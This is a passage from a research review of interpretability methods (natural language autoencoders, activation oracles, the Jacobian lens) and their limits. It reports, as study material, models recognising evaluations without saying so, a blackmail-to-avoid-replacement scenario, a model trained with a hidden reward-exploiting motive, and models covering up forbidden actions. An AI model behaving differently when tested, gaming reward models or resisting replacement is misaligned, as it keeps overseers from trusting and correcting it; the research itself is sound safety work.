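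This loss does not require readable English. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned both copies on summaries that Claude had written of the text up to each activation, which gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4. They then penalised the verbalizer for drifting far from that style. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French hardly worsened the reconstructions, so the verbalizers were probably not using a hidden code.

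The reconstructor can also turn an edited description into a steering vector. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation at that token. Odd answers became much more common, although the edit added no mention of odd numbers.

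### Unvoiced awareness of evaluation

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. When one such version replied in Russian, the NLA descriptions had mentioned Russian even before the prompt's only plausible cue, the word "vodka". This led the team to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer itself, and a separate method for tracing the influence of individual features supported this.

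The most important finding was about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test may behave differently in real use. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined without mentioning any suspicion of a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

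In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, but less than 1% of real conversations. The rate exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, no transcript contained a stated suspicion of being tested.

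Since nobody can observe directly whether a model takes a situation to be a test, the researchers checked whether the measure responded to changes that should affect it:

- It was generally higher on evaluations than on real use.
- It rose and fell as expected in six evaluations when they steered the model with a vector built from one prompt announcing a test and a matched prompt without the announcement.
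- It stayed level or fell in all 11 evaluations that they rewrote to look more realistic, though several of the differences were within noise.

The percentage of transcripts flagged depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, the measure would flag about 5% of transcripts. In the blackmail scenario, the model openly voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the measure flagged. The measure is therefore suitable for comparing conditions, but not for estimating how often a model recognises a test.

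In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond to these changes the same way. Recognising SWE-bench's format is indeed different from concluding that nobody will use the code. The steering result partly answers this objection, because its vector came from prompts that differed in whether they announced a test. But it shows only that the verbalizer can decode such a vector, not that the same content caused the flags on unsteered transcripts.

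NLAs also helped uncover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. This version tried to exploit supposed biases in the models that score answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An auditing agent with an NLA identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts without seeing the training data, while agents with other tools succeeded in less than 3%. The test was fairly favourable because earlier work on the same model had shown which layer to examine. An NLA trained at a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not the motive behind them.

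### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, describes a simpler translator that needs no second language model. Applying the unembedding directly to a middle layer, a method called the logit lens, ignores everything later layers would do to the activation. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, approximates their average effect with one matrix for each layer $\ell$:

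$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}\left[\frac{\partial x_{L,s}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad p = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,N(J_\ell\,x_{\ell,t})\big)$$

Here $x_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, $x_{L,s}$ is the final layer's activation at token $s$, $N$ is the rescaling just before the unembedding $W_U$, and $p$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The fraction in brackets is a Jacobian, which measures how each number in the final layer's activation changes when each number in the activation at layer $\ell$ changes slightly. The average is taken over a thousand prompts and includes effects on both the current token and later ones. Suppose changing the activation slightly in some direction raises the score of "basketball" by 0.3 in one context, 0.1 in another and 0.2 in a third. The lens uses the average, 0.2, in every context. It therefore has the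 form of a general mapping, but its accuracy needs to be tested.

Later tokens matter because models often retrieve information before they use it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan, where a model already retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", although that is unlikely to be the next word.

The July paper uses the name J-space for the representations that the lens picks out. It compares them to the global workspace, which in one theory of the brain is a shared store that makes a few items available to many processes. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five while introspecting, the lens produced "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. According to Anthropic, a model still converses normally when researchers block its J-space, but it loses its more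 complex abilities. In evaluations, the lens sometimes produced "fake" or "fictional", and ablating these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

The reviewer questions how much can be concluded from that last result. Ablation may simply stop the model from writing words such as "fake" in its reasoning, and those words affect what it does next. The reviewer still expects some real effect, because the unablated model did not blackmail anyone even when it voiced no suspicion.

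The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In October 2026, Anthropic presented the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and learns a weight for each Jacobian. The learned weights mostly serve to discard groups that give poor results. The result is still one linear map per layer, but it identifies the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

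Evidence from other models is mixed. The reviewer's team reproduced several of the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 prompts, and considers the lens good for suggesting hypotheses but less good for confirming them. A reader commented that the lens scored 0.746 at detecting when models silently follow hints, while a method based on word counts scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the ordinary logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in that much older model. Increasing the number of text sequences from 30 to 150 made almost no difference.

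### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were common throughout training but did not become more common as it went on. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* and found that false claims did become more common.

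Lek and colleagues split each description into separate claims and had a language model check them against the source text. In the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic had released, the source text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the claims. In the researchers' own training runs, the correlation between FVE and an index of defects was 0.78 in Qwen, 0.96 in Gemma and 0.90 in Apertus, an open Swiss model. These correlations overstate the problem because any two quantities that rise over a training run will correlate whatever the cause, half of the index measured bad writing rather than false claims, and unsupported content rose by at most 11 percentage points.

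A claim can also be absent from the text but true of the activation. The early mentions of Russian in the Opus 4.6 audit would have counted as unsupported, but they were the useful part. Some unsupported claims are false, however. When a text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description offered three different invented names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, because those claims were more often true.

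Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that narrows it down to north or south is informative, but the average of those two directions is zero, as it was for all four. The description therefore does not reduce the expected squared error of the best single guess, and the verbalizer earns no extra reward for it. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the reconstructor to use the description to remove noise from a noisy copy of the activation. If the noisy copy could be pointing north or east, a description that rules out east reduces the error.

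The table shows the share of claims that the text did not support and the macro-F1 score for predicting, from the description alone, whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Macro-F1 accounts for both misses and false alarms for each outcome and has a maximum of 100.

| Model and training method | Unsupported claims | Predicting the type of reply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 83.7% | 74.9 |
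| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, standard | 77.8% | 82.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, standard | 81.3% | 73.6 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 69.6 |

Flow-NLA clearly reduces the problem, but most claims still lack support. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) instead rewarded true claims directly. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague, but using it for 50 extra rounds at the end made them substantially more accurate without making them vague.

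### Answers without a usable confidence

An oracle's answers are equally fluent whether right or wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on the secret-word task, where they were right 17–65% of the time. Prompting an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful information. One oracle gave a rating of 100 for both a right and a wrong answer about a model whose secret word was "blue".

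The researchers got a better, reasonably calibrated measure of confidence by asking the same question 20 times and calculating the share of replies that agreed. In that example, the share was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Scoring each of the 20 possible words directly worked better still, and more than doubled accuracy in one case, but it requires a list of possible answers, which someone looking for an unknown secret would not have. Measuring agreement works without a list, but only if the answers are specific enough to compare. Torrielli and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jakkli and others, which found that about half of an oracle's free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check.

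Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider NLAs less susceptible to leading questions because the verbalizer receives no question. In oracles they trained themselves, rewording a question changed scores by up to 10%. When they asked one oracle why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, its answer was a fabricated theory about memorable brand names.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

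Šekrst and Geld's main argument would apply even to an NLA that never invented anything. Successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation, but the description could still be wrong about what the activation does in the model.

The editing experiments are the best reply, because changing a description's meaning changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld accept that this establishes a causal link, but they point out that the edited vector may act like an extra instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. In that case, the edit would not show that the original state was a belief about rewards. For prediction, whether the same edit would have the same effect elsewhere matters more than whether the state counts as a belief. The published edits cover only a couple of prompts, and changing a poem's rhyme from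 "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time.

Another reply is to describe a process instead of a state. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a translator that would take the change in activations between an earlier and a later layer and describe the computation in words. The translator is still a proposal with early results.

### Testing descriptions as forecasts

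A practical question related to this objection is whether a reader with a description predicts behaviour better than a reader with only the prompt and reply. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, using unexpected model behaviour on mostly real user prompts.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained the function randomNum(max, min) and wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the range is 2 to 11. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after an investigating agent renamed the parameters a and b, so the original names had apparently caused the error. The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at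 most 15.

Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability of each claim, either from the transcript alone or with up to five queries to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE with labelled features. On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, the tools changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all settings, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. The researchers also found no improvement on Qwen3-8B, or when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

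The tools' output changed individual predictions, but the improvements and errors cancelled out. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the NLA's output stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument well, because the output included the content of the state but not its role.

The test favours predictions made from the transcript in some ways. Every cause was visible in the prompt, and the predictor was a much stronger model than the targets. Tools that read activations may help more when the text contains no clue, as when a model recognises that it is being evaluated but doesn't say so, but answers in those cases can't be checked as directly. The researchers also barred the tools from intervening on the model, since that would come close to running the experiment. No one knows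 how high a score is possible, because some effects may be unpredictable until someone tries the edit.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest that the same kinds of tool succeed in auditing games because narrow fine-tuning leaves a concept in the activations that is unrelated to the prompt, such as a secret word, and an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In their account, a natural mistake usually comes from something that belongs in the prompt, so it does not stand out.

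Defenders of NLAs value them mainly for suggesting hypotheses. To test this, the researchers described four behaviours from the NLA paper to two Claude models that predate the paper and asked them to guess the causes. For each model and behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The descriptions came from people who already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, the result weakens the case that the audit's discoveries required reading activations.

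Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit. They had an NLA describe Qwen3-8B's activations on questions the model answered wrongly, and asked a judge whether a misleading hint had caused the error. Performance improved over the first 100 rounds of training but not afterwards, and changes to the method that helped on most other tests did not help on this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

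In their most favourable result, Qwen3-8B was better at identifying a writer's native language, age group or historical period from descriptions of its own activations than from the text, under almost every wording of the question. The activations therefore held information that Qwen could not report when asked. But Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone than Qwen did from the descriptions, so whether a translation adds anything also depends on which model is reading.

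The scores for predicting the type of reply in Lek and colleagues' table are weaker evidence of forecasting than they may appear. The activation came from the first token of the reply, when the model had already begun to answer or refuse. The judge also did not see the prompt, so the scores cannot show that the description added any information beyond what the prompt contained.

Training on behaviour worked better. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on the results of their prompt edits, and both became much better at predicting the effects of new edits, including edits to prompts from a different source. They came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the transcripts. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The improvement therefore seems to have come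 from the behavioural data, not from special access to internal states.

All three translators worked on prompts unlike those used to build them, though NLA descriptions captured themes much more reliably than details. They also worked on some new tasks, such as finding secret words and hidden motives, but oracles and NLAs did not help predict how changing a prompt would alter ordinary behaviour. Oracles trained on an original model could also interpret fine-tuned versions of it. The NLA that found Haiku's hidden motive is weaker evidence of such transfer, because its training started from the fine-tuned model. The training methods for oracles and NLAs worked in several model families, but each translator was specific to one model and its close variants. The J-lens needs a new matrix for every layer of every model, and it succeeded on a recent Qwen model but failed on GPT-2.

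## Why a mapping holds in one setting and fails in another

Descriptions of activations often captured what the activations were about, but they did not help anyone predict how changing the prompt would affect the model's answer. Causal inference, the study of when evidence supports claims about cause and effect, treats what activations are about and how a change affects the answer as separate questions that need separate evidence. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use causal inference to explain why so many findings about language models hold in the setting where researchers made them and fail elsewhere.

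### Association, intervention and counterfactual

They start from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions. The table applies it to refusal.

| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations accompany refusals? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | This layer produces refusal |
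| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or the change will work against new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt that got past the safeguards, what change would have caused a refusal? | That change would have worked in this run | The same change works on other prompts |

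Evidence at one level, such as the total effect on a set of prompts, does not justify a claim at the next, such as the effect on each prompt. Suppose a steering vector raises refusals from 20 to 60 of 100 harmful prompts. It may have turned 40 answers into refusals and changed nothing else, or it may have turned 60 answers into refusals and all 20 original refusals into answers. Tan and colleagues found reversals like those 20.

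Researchers can test a single edit by running the same prompt with and without it, so Joshi and colleagues' description of counterfactual claims as "largely unverifiable" seems too strong for that case. It is harder to verify claims about edits that nobody has run, and to decide what to hold fixed during an edit. When researchers knock out the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads take over the copying. The name-movers therefore look dispensable if the backup heads are free to respond, but essential if researchers hold the backup heads at their outputs from before the knockout.

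To attribute a behavioural disposition to a model is to make counterfactual claims about it. Calling a model deceptive, for example, means claiming that it would have lied if it had had a reason to. Correlations and average effects are not enough to establish such claims, and when researchers check a counterfactual, the result covers only one run. To infer a disposition, they need grounds for expecting the same relation in circumstances they have not tested.

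In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the level of evidence behind each of 186 claims with the level its wording implied. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence, such as when a paper describes the result of a patching experiment as "the circuit" for a behaviour. That share depends on how they interpreted common verbs. They counted "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, though some researchers may mean only that a probe can read the property. They attribute the mismatch more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

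### What the evidence leaves open

Even evidence at the right level may fit several answers. An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question, such as the share of prompts on which a vector causes refusal. An equivalence class is a set of explanations that fit the available evidence equally well. The estimand is identifiable if it has the same value under every explanation in the class.

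A small calculation shows how a probe can be perfect in one setting and useless in another. Let $h$ be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, let $r$ be 1 if the model is about to refuse and 0 if it is not, and suppose that a probe's score is

$$s = a\,h + b\,r$$

In the training data, the model refuses every harmful request and no others, so $h = r$ and every pair of weights with $a + b = 1$ gives perfect scores. The data determine only the sum of the weights. If a jailbreak then gets the model to answer a harmful request, $h = 1$ and $r = 0$, so the score is $a$. This is 1 if the probe learned harmfulness, 0 if it learned refusal, and in between if it learned a mixture.

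Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction came from data of this kind, and Zhao and colleagues had to find prompts on which harmfulness and refusal came apart. Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals had the same structure, with the true bit and the rewarded answer in place of harmfulness and refusal. On this account, a mapping can survive a large change of subject or language if the properties that went together in training still go together, and fail after a small change that separates them. (A map between two models can also fail because its fitting prompts hardly varied along the relevant direction.)

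Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet distinguishes them. Their sparse shift autoencoder learns from pairs of texts that differ in several unknown ways. It can provably recover the concepts that vary, though not their order or scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it cannot separate them.

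Ordinary autoencoders leave more open. If $E$ is the encoder, $D$ the decoder and $T$ any invertible transformation, then

$$D(E(x)) = (D \circ T^{-1})\big((T \circ E)(x)\big)$$

The right-hand side describes a different autoencoder, with different features but exactly the same reconstruction error. Training an SAE to use few active features rules out many choices of $T$, but several dictionaries can still score about equally well. A low error therefore does not show that a dictionary contains the concepts the model uses, and two training runs can produce different dictionaries.

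How precisely features must be identified depends on the purpose. According to Joshi and colleagues, a yes-or-no classifier still works if the features are recovered only as an invertible linear mixture, because a new probe can undo the mixing. Steering requires knowing which subspace belongs to the concept, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating the individual elements. This may be one reason probes transferred between models better than steering vectors did in Sadeghi and Becker's tests.

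The remaining term, transportability, concerns whether an effect measured in one setting will hold in another. Suppose a vector makes a model refuse 90% of harmful requests written in plain language and 30% of those disguised as fiction. If nine tenths of the test prompts are plain, the average refusal rate is 84%. If users disguise half of their requests, the average should fall to 60%. This forecast holds only if the rate for each kind of request stays the same and researchers know how common each kind is. They also have no refusal rate for kinds of request that the test didn't include.

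So far, the theory has explained failures better than it has predicted them. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question whether transportability criteria could predict in advance which prompts a model edit will work on.

### Several explanations of one network

All of this assumes that researchers know which variables to look for. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability lead to a single explanation when researchers don't know the variables. They trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation.

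They used both of the field's main strategies. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its parts. The second is to start with an algorithm and search for neurons that hold its variables, using interchange interventions like those of Huang and colleagues. Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Many circuits computed XOR perfectly, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. More than one algorithm matched the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and the same algorithm could be located in different groups of neurons.

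The same neuron can look like different logic gates depending on the cut-off applied to its activation. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has an activation of 0 when both are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. It looks like an OR gate with a cut-off of 0.5 and an AND gate with a cut-off of 1.5. XOR can be computed by algorithms that use either gate, so an explanation of how a network computes XOR could begin with either description.

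The argument depends on accepting any explanation that passes the standard tests. Researchers can block it by adding further tests, such as checking which cut-off the next layer responds to. Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria and a framework that requires several kinds of evidence at once. They also consider no longer requiring an explanation to be unique, and asking only that it be useful for prediction or control.

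Non-uniqueness matters little for XOR because there are only four possible inputs, and explanations that are right on all four make the same predictions. A language model has more possible inputs than anyone can test, so explanations that agree on the tested inputs may disagree on the rest. In Li and colleagues' models, for example, counting brackets and checking their nesting gave the same answers on the tested inputs but different answers on others. For prediction, non-uniqueness matters when the explanations that fit the tests imply different behaviour in a case that someone cares about.

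### A map that can fit anything

The problem becomes much worse if researchers can use any map they like between a network and an algorithm. Distributed alignment search, which Huang and colleagues used to find the steps of the price task, considers only linear subspaces. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network. Roughly, the argument goes as follows:

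1. Assume that every input produces a different activation at each layer. An activation then identifies its input, so whatever an algorithm would compute from the input is also a function of the activation.
2. A flexible enough invertible map can rearrange the activation so that one group of numbers holds one variable of the algorithm and another group holds the next, even if the network itself never uses these variables.
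3. Researchers replace one variable with its value from another prompt and convert the result back into an activation. Assume that the later layers can produce any possible answer, given a suitable activation. The map can then be chosen so that the converted activation yields the answer the algorithm predicts.
4. Every swap therefore has the predicted effect, and the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

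The map itself has performed the algorithm's computation, much as a codebook with a separate entry for every page could turn a telephone directory into *Hamlet*. The formal definition does require the algorithm and the network to give the same outputs on ordinary inputs, so only the claim about the intermediate steps becomes uninformative.

Using non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy for the name-choosing algorithm in language models with random weights. They also found good matches in the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task. A model with random weights has not learned to choose a name, so its perfect score shows that the test is too easy to pass.

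The argument fails if only linear maps are allowed, because a linear map cannot pick out an arbitrary function of the activation. But this restriction assumes that networks store the relevant variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some are not stored this way. They see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. However, they found that simpler maps became sufficient for a perfect match as the Pythia models trained. This suggests a partial remedy, which is to compare how complex a map the trained and untrained models need, even when both can reach 100%.

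Other interpretability methods also need this kind of control. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found regions that seemed to respond to emotion, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that probes, SAEs and even causal methods have produced plausible explanations of random networks. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against explicit rival hypotheses. That uncertainty would have to include the disagreement between circuit-finding methods.

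### Different circuits with the same behaviour

The same behaviour can come from many different mechanisms, which philosophers call multiple or many-to-one realization. In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of a circuit that produces a rhythm in crustacean stomachs, varying the strength of the connections and the properties of the cells. They found that very different settings could produce almost the same rhythm. A biologist who measured the strength of a connection in one animal therefore could not safely assume that it would be the same in another.

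A general mapping may still exist at a more abstract level. Suppose a behaviour depends on the product of two quantities, $a$ and $b$. One circuit has $a = 2$ and $b = 6$, and another has $a = 3$ and $b = 4$. A rule about what follows from $a = 2$ doesn't apply to the second circuit, but a rule about the product covers both, since each gives 12. Previous-token heads are a real example. Their layer varied between Pythia seeds, so someone still has to find the right heads in each new model.

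If we add 1 to $a$ in both circuits, the products change from 12 to 18 and 16. We could not have predicted this difference just from knowing that both products were 12. A mapping at the abstract level can therefore describe how two models behave now without predicting how they will respond when their details change, as they do in further training. It can also fail to predict their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs if their mechanisms agree only on familiar ones.

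The mapping also fails if the different mechanisms have nothing in common except the behaviour. The statement that a model refuses whenever it is in a state that leads to refusal is true of every model and predicts nothing. Refusal partly fits this case, because the features Joad and colleagues found in all kinds of refusal can make a model refuse but do not show which requests it will refuse.

### What the research groups concluded

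These results make it harder to show that an explanation of a large model is right, though none of them proves that a full explanation is impossible. The largest research groups have changed their plans, partly because progress has been slow.

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced on 1 December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that near-complete accounts "still feel far out of reach" and that partial understanding has already been useful for safety. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, concrete tests chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal.

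One interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could rebuild activations from a few features, but found it hard to say what a lower error meant. The team learned more from testing its prediction that classifiers built on a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, which mostly turned out to be false.

Their main example of the new approach is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the model showed misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases. In a talk given at the same time, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) emphasises that this simple method worked better than more complicated ones.

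Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the task but fail at the real goal. For example, the 8% figure is a good estimate of how the model would behave outside a test only if subtracting the vector removed the model's awareness of being tested and changed little else. A pragmatic researcher also has to determine whether it did, which is a question about identifiability.

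Another objection, made in the forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, is that researchers who must outperform methods that ignore a model's internals will keep whatever performs best, whether or not it adds to understanding. One commenter on DeepMind's announcement doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their work would be useful. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements.

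DeepMind's team does not claim that the ambitious approach is impossible or that others should stop pursuing it. Nanda himself seems more pessimistic. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead and sees no way to deeply and reliably understand what AI systems are thinking.

Anthropic's interpretability team explained a similar change on 3 December 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's main aim used to be to fully understand neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable parts and explaining how the parts interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at different levels of abstraction.

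Much of the argument is about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If less of a model's thinking appears in its output, monitors will have to read more of it from the activations. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why.

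In this kind of investigation, investigators ask whether the model would still have acted as it did if part of its situation had been different. This question is counterfactual, so it still requires the hardest level of evidence, even without full decomposition. But the task is narrower, because investigators can rerun one known incident with changes and need not explain everything else the model does.

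Cammarata, at Goodfire, is more hopeful about explaining whole networks. In the essay that makes the case for readable neurons, Cammarata recommends studying a network's own neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running experiments at a scale people could not manage. Cammarata reports mostly understanding one complete image classifier and finding that versions of it across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, far below the share in the recent audits. Differences in models, tools and criteria account for an unknown part of that increase. Cammarata presents the optimistic view as a working hypothesis.

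If the hypothesis is right, researchers need no dictionary, which removes one source of non-uniqueness but not the others. Méloux and colleagues found their competing circuits and algorithms without a dictionary, in networks of a few neurons each, so even a correct description of every neuron could leave open what a group of them computes together.
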